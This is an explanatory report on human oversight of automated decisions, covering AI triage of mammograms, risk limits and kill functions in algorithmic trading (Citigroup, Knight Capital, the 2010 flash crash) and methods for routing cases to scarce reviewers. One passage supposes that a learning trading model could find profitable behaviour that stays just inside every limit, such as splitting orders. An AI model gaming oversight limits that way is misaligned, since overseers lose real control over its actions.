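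The AI's label may also affect how radiologists read scans. Of the 45 cancers they found in scans labelled normal, 20 were among 154,891 scans in the group that used the AI viewer. The other 25 were among 107,164 scans in the group that didn't, nearly twice the rate. Radiologists may have trusted the label too much (automation bias). But a radiologist who noticed something odd could also have moved the scan to the usual viewer before reporting it, and any cancer would then have counted in the other group.

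### How much time unread scans would save

Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes 6.5 full-time posts in Norway, out of 70.7 radiologist posts at the country's breast centres. They allow a minute per reading, more than the measured average, to avoid underestimating the work. The table applies each design's reduction in reading work to those 6.5 posts. Only the figure for AI as second reader comes from Hovda and colleagues.

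| Arrangement | People who read a low-risk scan | Cut in readings | Posts saved in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses one or two readers (MASAI) | 1 | 44% | 2.9 |
| AI replaces one of two readers | 1 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Nobody reads scans labelled normal (PRAIM, calculated) | 0 | 57% | 3.7 |
| Nobody reads low-risk scans (AITIC) | 0 | 64% | 4.1 |

Most of the saving comes from removing the second reader. Going from the MASAI arrangement to the AITIC one would save about 1.3 more posts nationwide, less than 2% of the radiologists' total work. That estimate is probably too high, because the readings it removes are the quickest. A programme could save more by also giving the riskier scans only one reader, but AITIC did not test that.

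Changes in the recall rate can affect radiologists' workload as much as leaving scans unread. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. If recalls in Norway rose by 14.8%, as they did in AITIC, the extra appointments would take about 0.9 posts. That would leave a net saving of 3.2 posts, about the same as from using AI as the second reader with no change in recalls. If recalls instead fell by 15%, as in the PRAIM calculation, the saving would grow by a similar amount. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would more than cancel the saving from replacing a reader.

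The balance may differ in countries where screening takes up more of radiologists' time. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial* that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. A programme that struggles to find one reader for every scan has a stronger reason to leave some unread than one that only wants to free its second readers.

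Leaving some scans unread might also help radiologists find cancers in the rest. In AITIC, about 0.8% of all women had a cancer that either strategy found, compared with 2.1% of the women whose scans the AI strategy sent to radiologists. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reading scans with a higher rate of cancer could make radiologists more alert. It is unknown whether a rise from 0.8% to 2.1% is enough to make a difference, because experiments on this effect have mostly tested much larger changes.

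### The risks of leaving scans unread

A small miss rate still adds up in a national programme. England screens about 2.1 million women a year. If AI labelled scans there as it did in these studies and nobody read the low-risk ones, the programme would miss roughly 200 to 320 cancers a year that radiologists would otherwise have found. The lower figure uses the rate from PRAIM and the higher one the rate from MASAI. Both are rough because women screened in England are older than the Swedish women in MASAI and wait longer between screens. The programme could still improve overall if AI support helped radiologists find more than that many extra cancers in the scans they do read, though that would be little reassurance to a woman whose visible cancer was missed because nobody read her scan.

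AI may also miss particular kinds of cancer more often than others. In MASAI, radiologists found more cancers overall with AI support than without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40). These tumours often look subtle on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that AI gives lobular cancers unusually low scores. If AI does have this weakness, a radiologist who reads the scan might catch the cancers it misses.

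Results from one programme may not apply in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI reading scans alone. It measured accuracy as the chance that the AI scores a scan with cancer higher than one without. Accuracy averaged 0.89, but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. The review concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist. It also recommends that each programme first test a system on its own scans. Its search ended in December 2025, before the AITIC results.

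The AI's scores can shift. Transpara was set to give about 70% of scans a score from 1 to 7, but in MASAI 76% scored in that range. MASAI used one make of scanner and one version of the software. PRAIM covered five makes of scanner, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, so its conditions were closer to those of a national programme. A new scanner or a software update could lower the scores of thousands of cancers at once, whereas a tired radiologist affects only their own cases.

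If one radiologist still read each scan, staff could notice such a shift fairly soon. Radiologists normally find about one cancer in 5,000 low-risk scans, and in a programme that screens hundreds of thousands of women a year, a rise in that rate would be visible. If nobody reads those scans, the first sign might be an increase in interval cancers one or two years later. A programme that leaves scans unread would need some other check, such as having radiologists read a random sample.

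A programme that left some scans unread would also need another way to deal with symptoms. In MASAI's AI group, about 15% of recalls were made because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump, and not because of her mammogram. Some of these women had low-risk scans. The programme would have to send women with symptoms to a doctor whatever score the AI gave.

Software failures are easier to handle. The AI produced no score for 0.7% of scans in the AI group, and those scans received ordinary double reading. A programme would have to keep enough readers for such cases, and would need many more if the system went down for a day.

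### Approval, consent and responsibility

Current European rules and guidelines are based on people reading the scans. European guidelines recommend double reading, and a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each scan in Germany's programme. Vara has the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, as a tool that sorts scans to assist radiologists. Giving a woman her result without a radiologist reading her scan is a different use.

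Hovda and colleagues understand the EU's AI Act to require people to oversee AI decisions in health care, so they regard replacing one of the two readers with AI as the largest reduction now possible in Europe. But they add that oversight still needs to be defined, and that it might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AITIC researchers want more work on the legal, safety and ethical questions before then.

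The trials provide little evidence on whether women would accept an unread scan. Only 0.2% of women opted out of MASAI, but a radiologist read every scan in that trial. Women in AITIC consented, but two radiologists also read their scans without AI. When NHS England invited women to join EDITH, its national clinical director for cancer assured them that a specialist would still see every scan. The EDITH researchers will interview some women about AI in screening and why they opted out. The answers could be useful, though people may feel differently about AI that replaces a radiologist than about AI that assists one.

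It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed cancer. In MASAI, a radiologist made the final decision on every scan, which Lång and colleagues describe as a practical way to meet existing legal requirements. In a programme that followed the AITIC strategy, no person would have judged the low-risk scans. The programme could ask a radiologist to sign those results in bulk, but the radiologist would be reviewing them in name only. It would be more honest for the programme to take responsibility for the score below which it leaves scans unread, tell women that it does so, and publish how many cancers it misses as a result.

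### Other kinds of medical imaging

Mammography is unusually well suited to leaving scans unread. Readers look for one disease in a standard set of images, and few of the women have it. Most women return for another scan within a few years, and cancer registries record the cancers that appear in between. European programmes also begin with two people reading each scan, so they can remove one and still have a person look at every scan.

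Even within breast screening, results may not carry over from one technique to another. AITIC used the same AI in the same programme for both techniques, yet cancers were about five times as common among unread tomosynthesis scans as among unread mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a more favourable result from Norway, where researchers applied AI to 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations and calculated that it could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Like AITIC, the study relied on radiologists who had already read the scans.

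Chest X-rays are a harder case. Between 1% and 20% of them show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of AI that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones without a radiologist. At the upper end, far fewer scans could safely go unread. A chest X-ray can also show many diseases, and an AI system has to rule out all of them before calling the image normal.

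The same problem arises with CT. A lung cancer screening CT, like a mammogram, has one main purpose, but it also shows the heart and other organs, where a radiologist may notice something important. Doctors order most other CT scans because a patient has symptoms or a known illness. Even when such a scan shows no cancer, the doctor may need an explanation for the symptoms.

Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, often see cases only after other doctors have found something suspicious. In PRAIM, about 60% of the women for whom doctors recommended a biopsy had cancer. Leaving some healthy samples unread would save little time because there are so few of them, and each mistake could leave a patient with a suspicious scan untreated. Cervical screening is more like mammography, because laboratories examine cell samples from large numbers of healthy women. A laboratory would still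 need its own trial, with follow-up long enough to count the cancers it missed.

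## How is trading overseen when no one can review each order?

An order on a modern exchange may be out of date within a millisecond, so regulators don't expect people to approve each one. Instead, they require trading firms to test their software before using it, put automatic limits on the orders it can send, watch it while it runs, and be able to cancel all of its open orders at once.

The New York Stock Exchange received 1.2 trillion messages on its peak day in April 2025, compared with about 350 billion on a volatile day four years earlier, according to its president, Lynn Martin, quoted in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (Roytburg, 2025). Most messages place, change or cancel an order. Spread evenly over the main trading session of six and a half hours, 1.2 trillion messages would be about 51 million a second. Reviewing each one for six minutes, as in the running example, would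 take 15 billion people a full working day. Volumes have stayed high since. ICE, which owns the exchange, reports that its 25 busiest days for messages all fell in 2025.

Trading firms also react far faster than people can. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that the exchange's equipment allows a firm to respond to a price update in as little as 2,787 nanoseconds, less than three millionths of a second. In the most active products, about ten firms respond within 2,830 nanoseconds. A person needs around a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, about 70,000 times as long.

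### Limits, monitoring and the kill function

The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 15 requires a firm to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The firm needs:

- price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range
- a maximum value for an order, in money
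- a maximum volume for an order, such as a number of shares
- a maximum number of messages
- throttles that switch off a trading strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Firms build these limits as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and often add soft blocks, which warn the trader but can be overridden. If a firm wants to send an order that a hard block has stopped, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only. People therefore still review individual orders, but only in rare exceptions, when there is time.

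Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and risk staff who don't report to that trader to watch for signs of disorderly trading while the software runs. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Article 12 requires a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of a firm's open orders on every exchange but can't undo completed trades. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

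The United States adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule makes brokers responsible for controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that fall outside set price or size limits, appear to be duplicates, or would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit (US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The American rule leaves more of the detail to the firm than the European one does.

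Exchanges also set limits. Deutsche Börse restricts each trading connection to between 50 and 250 transactions a second and disconnects a firm's session if it keeps exceeding its limit. These limits protect the exchange's computers from faulty software but don't test whether the orders make sense.

Under these rules, software checks every order, but only for a few measurable properties. People choose the limits and respond to alerts, so they are on the loop for most orders. The rules can fail if people set a limit badly or don't act on an alert, and both happened at Citigroup.

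### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, but entered an order worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. They reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

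A tool that the trader could have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as an order for 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each, and created orders in 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked like the expected number, and the trader carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

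At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The pop-up showed only 18 lines at a time, and reading every warning at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The only warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, didn't include a figure. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

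The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then asked the trader to confirm the remaining orders and showed their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK, even though this was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The large number of warnings explains only part of the failure, because the trader also approved a short message that plainly showed the problem.

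The order went to an algorithm designed to spread the selling over the day, which limited the damage. The trading system refused seven orders, worth $7 billion, because data was missing or markets were closed. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 it issued 284 alerts, one for each remaining order, because all were worth more than $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a team that mostly handled clients' orders. That team did not escalate the alerts. When share prices fell, it called other desks and checked the news to find out why.

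Another team monitored the firm's trading for signs of market disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering team at 09:31 and, having had no reply, followed up four hours later. The trader had already noticed the problem after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The system showed a large and growing bet against European shares. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

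By that time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The table separates the automatic controls from the points at which people could have stopped the order.

| Control | Who or what acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | Software | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
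| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Trader | Overrode the soft blocks |
| Confirmation showing $196 billion | Trader | Clicked OK |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | Software | Refused 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Covering team | Did not escalate them |
| Limits during trading | Software | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Alerts about suspended orders | Second monitoring team | Saw 8 of 234 and emailed after the cancellation |
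| Look at the risk system | Trader | Found the error and cancelled |

Software stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The regulators' headline figures differ slightly because the regulators count at different stages. The FCA says controls blocked $255 billion before the algorithm started, including the seven refused orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority emphasizes the $196 billion left after the hard blocks alone.

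The automated controls also fell short because of how people had set them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but nobody had added one in London. The FCA found that such a block would have stopped the entire order. The London limit for a single order was $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

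Citigroup fixed all three within two weeks. It added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit for single orders to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The basket limit is still 69 times the size of the intended $58 million trade. Hard blocks are good at catching absurd orders, but a mistake that turned $58 million into $1 billion could get past the basket limit. A person or another control would have to catch it.

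The firm also had reason to distrust its soft blocks. In August 2020 its internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. After a smaller error that November, a trader explained that the desk often saw the warning involved because of problems with market data. People who see many false alarms learn to dismiss warnings, so a soft block that goes off too often may soon offer no protection.

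An earlier fault at the same firm shows how limits and alerts can fail together. In May 2021 its software began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock, and the exchange, not the firm, noticed. Staff stopped it after 1,066,493 orders. A software bug had disabled the control that should have blocked duplicate orders, and because the alerts depended on that control, the monitoring staff received none. Live monitoring is a much better backup if it measures the firm's orders independently of the limits it backs up.

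### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Citigroup order was far too large. At Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, the individual trades were small, but there were too many of them. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on the old function.

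The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them until it had bought or sold the requested number of shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. If anything switched the function on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

Knight began using the new code on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

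Knight's faulty server received 212 customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, turned them into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Because the trades averaged only about 100 shares each, a limit on the size of each order would have helped little. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

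At the opening, senior staff at Knight saw an unusual position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

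Staff then tried to repair the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when technical staff should disconnect a faulty system. A kill function alone would not have solved this, since someone must know when to use it. People still looking for the cause may also hesitate to shut down a business.

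A simple automatic check could have made that decision for them. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, or stopped all trading once the firm's total position passed a limit. The system averaged about 7,400 trades every five seconds that morning, so an automatic halt after five seconds would have limited Knight to about 0.2% of the unwanted trades.

The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight had concluded in a review that it complied. In that review, Knight mainly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. After a test-data mistake cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight had made changes to prevent that mistake from recurring but had not examined other ways faulty orders could reach the market. Rules that require limits therefore depend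 on firms anticipating what could go wrong.

### The five-second pause in 2010

An exchange can also stop trading when prices move in a way that no single firm's controls are designed to catch. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Early in the crash, an investment firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

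The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts, then began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other buyers were left.

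At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group. The official report by two US regulators, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed.

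The five-second pause in trading was too short for anyone to review the market. CME Group (2010) said it gave traders enough time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the rally. Many of those responses presumably came from software, but the pause broke the cycle in which each sale set off another.

The timing fits that explanation well, though one episode can't show what prices would have done without the pause, and CME Group had an interest in praising its own control. The selling algorithm kept running until 2:51, selling into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore helped without anyone having to find the cause first, which Knight's staff were unable to do two years later. But the pause covered only one market, and CME Group urged regulators to require similar stops elsewhere, especially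 for shares, which trade on many separate exchanges.

### ESMA's 2026 guidance

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading. It draws on a review of firms' controls that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. ESMA (2026) found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but that they set and managed those limits in different ways and not always robustly. The briefing is guidance and does not bind firms.

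ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A limit that a trader or the trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Firms should check the original order, each smaller order made from it, and the running total of the smaller orders. Knight needed a check on the total, because its software kept trading after it had filled the original orders.

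ESMA recommends that traders should have to do something active to override a soft block, such as entering the details of the order again. This is better than a button that dismisses hundreds of warnings, but a trader who has confused two fields might repeat the mistake. If the system instead required the trader to enter the intended total value and compared it with its own calculation, $58 million would not match $444 billion. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the monitoring staff, so that someone other than the trader knows about the overrides.

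ESMA considers a firm to be trading algorithmically if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity of an order, or any other part of it except where to send it, even if a person approved the order. (Software that only points out an opportunity doesn't count, as long as the trader then places the order without an algorithm.) Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out, and may argue that this makes the trading human, but it doesn't exempt them from the requirement for automatic limits. Cigna, by contrast, relied on its doctors' signatures to meet a requirement for medical review.

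The briefing's advice on AI mostly applies the existing rules to new technology. When firms set their limits, they should consider the risks from AI-generated trading signals, since other software often turns these into orders without human intervention. They must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight for high-risk uses doesn't apply to AI-based trading, which is not on the Act's current list of those uses.

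ESMA also expects firms to count how often each limit is triggered and use the figures to judge whether the limit works. Publishing these figures would help outsiders too. Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from cases where they failed badly enough for a regulator to investigate. Nobody outside the firms can tell how many serious errors hard blocks stop on an ordinary day, or how many harmless orders they hold up.

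### What limits and monitoring leave uncovered

A firm's limits apply only to its own orders, but orders from several firms can do harm together even if each firm stays within its limits. In 2010 the selling algorithm and the high-frequency traders each responded to what the other had just done. A stricter price limit on the algorithm might have helped, but no firm could see all the orders the others were about to send. An exchange sees more of the orders and can stop trading, but only after prices have begun to move sharply.

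Limits are also poor at catching market manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders to give a false impression of demand, then cancels them before they are filled. Each order can look normal by itself, and the pattern and intent that make it manipulation may become clear only after many orders.

Article 13 of the European rules requires firms to monitor all their orders and trades automatically. Alerts must be generated by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. Staff then compare each suspicious case with the firm's other trading and report possible breaches to its compliance department. By then, other traders may already have lost money. Exchanges run similar checks across many firms. Martin said that the New York exchange uses AI for this because it couldn't do it "with a bunch of humans". The people who follow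 up the alerts have limited time, so too many alerts can overload them.

In a separate case, the FCA fined the same Citigroup firm £12.6 million for significant gaps in its surveillance for market abuse. Unlike a bad order, such a gap causes no sudden loss that would prompt someone to look for it.

Models that change after testing are even harder to oversee. A test shows how an algorithm behaved at the time, but a firm may later retrain it on new data. ESMA lists retraining among the changes that should prompt a firm to consider testing again. It also warns that many small adjustments, none big enough to call for a test, can add up to a model that behaves quite differently from the one the firm approved. A firm could guard against this by regularly comparing the current model with the last version it tested, instead of only with the previous day's version.

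Hard limits are more reliable than tests here, because a $250 million cap on an order works the same way whatever model produced the order. But a model that learns from results might find profitable behaviour that stays just inside every limit, such as splitting its orders as a human trader might. Limits also become outdated even when the model doesn't change, as Citigroup's 15% price control did.

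### Why it is harder to set limits for diagnoses

An order is mostly numbers, which software can check against data from outside the system that produced it. It can compare the price with the latest trades, the quantity with the number of shares that usually change hands in a day, and the value with the firm's capital. None of these checks requires deciding whether the trade is a good idea. The most dangerous errors also tend to be far outside the normal range, either in one order or in the running total.

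A wrong diagnosis usually has no such mark. When an AI system labels a mammogram normal, a mistaken label looks exactly like a correct one. A limit on the AI's risk score doesn't solve this, because the score comes from the system being checked, and a cancer that the AI overlooks will get a low score.

Trading firms can also limit their total loss, because they can measure their position at any moment. A cancer screening programme can't stop after its tenth missed cancer, because it won't learn about most missed cancers for months or years. A firm can offset a bad trade with profits elsewhere, but good results for other patients don't make up for one patient's missed cancer.

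Pausing or blocking automated decisions also does more harm in some fields than in others. A five-second pause in trading does little harm to most investors, and a trader can resubmit an order that was blocked by mistake. If a hospital's software held back doubtful results, patients would have to wait for someone to read the scans.

Numerical limits can still be useful outside trading. A hospital can block a drug dose above a safe maximum. A screening programme could stop using its AI if the share of scans it labels low-risk suddenly jumped, though the jump would not show which women had received a wrong result. An insurer could cap how many refusals a doctor signs in an hour, but someone would still have to read the files to check whether the refusals were right.

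## Which cases should the few human reviewers see?

Automatic limits stop errors that look extreme, but a wrong diagnosis or a wrongly refused claim usually looks ordinary. To find such errors with few reviewers, an organisation has to choose which cases to send to a person, which is usually called routing. It can pick the cases where the system is least certain, where a mistake would do the most harm, or where someone complains.

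In the running example, reviewers who choose their 50 cases an hour at random see an average of 0.05 errors out of the system's five. If the system instead refers its 50 most uncertain cases, and these include three of the five errors, the reviewers see 60 times as many errors with no extra staff. Nobody sees the other two errors, because the system was confident about those cases.

Routing also makes errors more common among the cases reviewers see. Each reviewer sees an error about every 100 minutes instead of every 100 hours, which may weaken the prevalence effect. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, together they stop 2.1 errors an hour with routing, compared with 0.035 under random choice.

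### Uncertainty and stakes

Many AI systems give each answer a score that indicates how likely it is to be right. For a language model, a developer can ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree.

Choosing cases by uncertainty alone ignores how much harm an error would do. A 20% chance of misfiling an email is less serious than a 1% chance of wrongly refusing cancer treatment. An organisation can account for both likelihood and harm by multiplying them. If wrongly refusing treatment would do 1,000 times as much harm as misfiling the email, the refusal has 50 times the expected harm and should go to a reviewer first.

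Some organisations select cases by their stakes, without using the system's confidence. A trading firm does this when a hard block stops a very large order until risk managers verify it. This can catch errors the software was confident about, because the size of an order doesn't depend on that confidence. But someone has to estimate the size of the harm, and an organisation may count only its own losses. An insurer that ranked refusals by claim size would rarely have a doctor read the file for a $350 blood test, however much the test mattered to the patient.

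### Learning to defer

Neither uncertainty nor stakes shows whether a person would do better than the machine. If a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, the AI may be very uncertain, but sending it to a radiologist achieves little. Learning to defer is a method that takes this into account. For each case, a model estimates m, the chance that the machine is wrong, and r, the chance that the reviewer would be wrong. The system refers the case if

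harm of an error × (m − r) > cost of a review

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 and a review costs 4. If the machine has a 3% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 1%, the expected benefit of a review is 20, which exceeds its cost, so the system refers the case. If both have a 40% chance of being wrong, the expected benefit is zero, so the machine decides the case even though it is far less certain than in the first example. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same rule to numerical predictions, where the system asks an expert if doing so is expected to reduce the loss by more than the expert's fee.

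*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018. Much of the later work builds on Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). It is hard to train a model directly on the number of mistakes that the machine and the expert make together, so Mozannar and Sontag found a substitute measure that is easy to train on and leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. In effect, they add "defer" to the list of possible answers and count it as correct whenever the expert was right. The method needs only examples of the expert's past decisions and the correct answers.

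An early medical test of routing used CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that Dvijotham and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2023. An existing AI scored each case. CoDoC learned at which scores doctors had been more reliable than the AI, and referred cases with those scores to doctors. On past mammograms from the British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut doctors' work by 66%. The researchers used readings that doctors had already made, so the result doesn't show how doctors would perform if they received only the referred scans. The Spanish screening trial AITIC later tested a simpler form of routing on new patients, leaving scans unread if they scored below a fixed threshold.

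### When reviewers' time runs out

A fixed threshold does not control how many cases reviewers receive. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a system that grades liver scarring referred 36 of 192 patients (19%) to a radiologist in one test, 26 of 99 (26%) in another and four of 50 (8%) in a third. Referral brought the result closer to the truth for 45 of these 66 patients and did not improve it for the other 21.

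When more cases pass the threshold than reviewers can take, the system should refer those with the highest expected benefit. Suppose 200 cases an hour in the running example have an expected benefit above 4, the cost of a review, but the reviewers can take only 50. If the 50th-ranked case has a benefit of 15, the threshold for that hour is effectively 15. A case worth 10 exceeds the cost of a review, but reviewing it would displace one worth at least 15. When some reviews take longer than others, the system should rank cases by benefit per minute. Two six-minute cases worth 15 each should come before a 12-minute case worth 20.

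With several reviewers, the system also has to decide who gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) describes a method that gives each expert their own workload limit and assigns cases using estimates of each expert's errors. The best reviewer for a case should not always get it. Suppose there is one X-ray and one CT scan to review, and Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana catches 95% of errors in X-rays and 90% in CT scans, while Ben catches 90% in X-rays and 50% in CT scans. The team catches more errors if Ana takes the CT scan and Ben takes the X-ray, even though Ana is better at both.

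These methods need to learn from many expert answers, which are hard to get if experts are already short of time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) studies how to train such a system with fewer answers.

Ranking an hour's cases also requires waiting until the hour is over. If each case needs an answer at once, the system has to decide whether to refer it without knowing what will arrive next. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, solve this with a referral threshold that changes with the queue. They penalize each referral for the review itself and for the extra waiting it causes, including for later cases.

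Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 2 for a review, and 1 for each round a case waits. The reviewer has an even chance of finishing a case in each round, and no more cases are expected. If the queue is empty, a new case waits one round on average, so referring it carries a total penalty of 3. Referring it is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 3% chance of being wrong. If nine cases are already waiting, the extra case adds about 19 rounds of waiting, and the threshold rises to 21%.

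Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions that language models had answered. Taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers could finish each referred question before the next arrived. When they were slower, a method that ignored the queue did much worse.

### Why routing can fail

The number of errors that routing finds depends on how often the system is uncertain when it is wrong. The figure of three errors in five is only an assumption. Saketos and colleagues warn that a language model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time. People can also exploit routing, for instance by making a fraudulent claim look routine.

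Adding reviewers does little to catch confident errors. In the running example, two wrong decisions an hour remain among 4,950 cases. A second team of five reading those cases at random would come across one error about every 50 hours.

Reviewers can use an AI's uncertainty to decide when to ignore it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a mammography tool that marks its own assessment as reliable or uncertain and, if it is uncertain, suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 93% or 95% with the new tool (Hall gives both figures). The test must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see, because only 66.4% of the scans that came back negative without AI were actually free of cancer, compared with more than 99% in real screening.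 The reliability label also gives radiologists more reason to trust the tool when it wrongly marks a cancer as reliably negative.

The scores must also be well calibrated if an organisation multiplies them by the harm an error would cause or compares the result with the cost of a review. Calibrated scores match how often the system is wrong, so about 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of error should turn out to be errors. Ranking cases by uncertainty alone can work without calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores.

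Both the order and the calibration can fail when the cases change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or fraudsters adopt a new method. Suppose reviewers can handle 50 cases an hour, and the scores drift until 100 an hour pass a fixed threshold instead of 50. After an eight-hour day, 400 cases will be waiting. Always referring the 50 highest-scoring cases each hour avoids the queue but hides the drift, so the organisation should also track how many cases would have passed the old threshold.

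Correcting the scores requires knowing the right answers, and the organisation usually learns these only for cases that a person reviewed. If the system looks reliable on a type of case after a few lucky reviews, it may stop referring those cases, and the organisation may never discover the mistake. A system that is right on only 80% of such cases has an 11% chance of getting the first ten reviewed cases all right.

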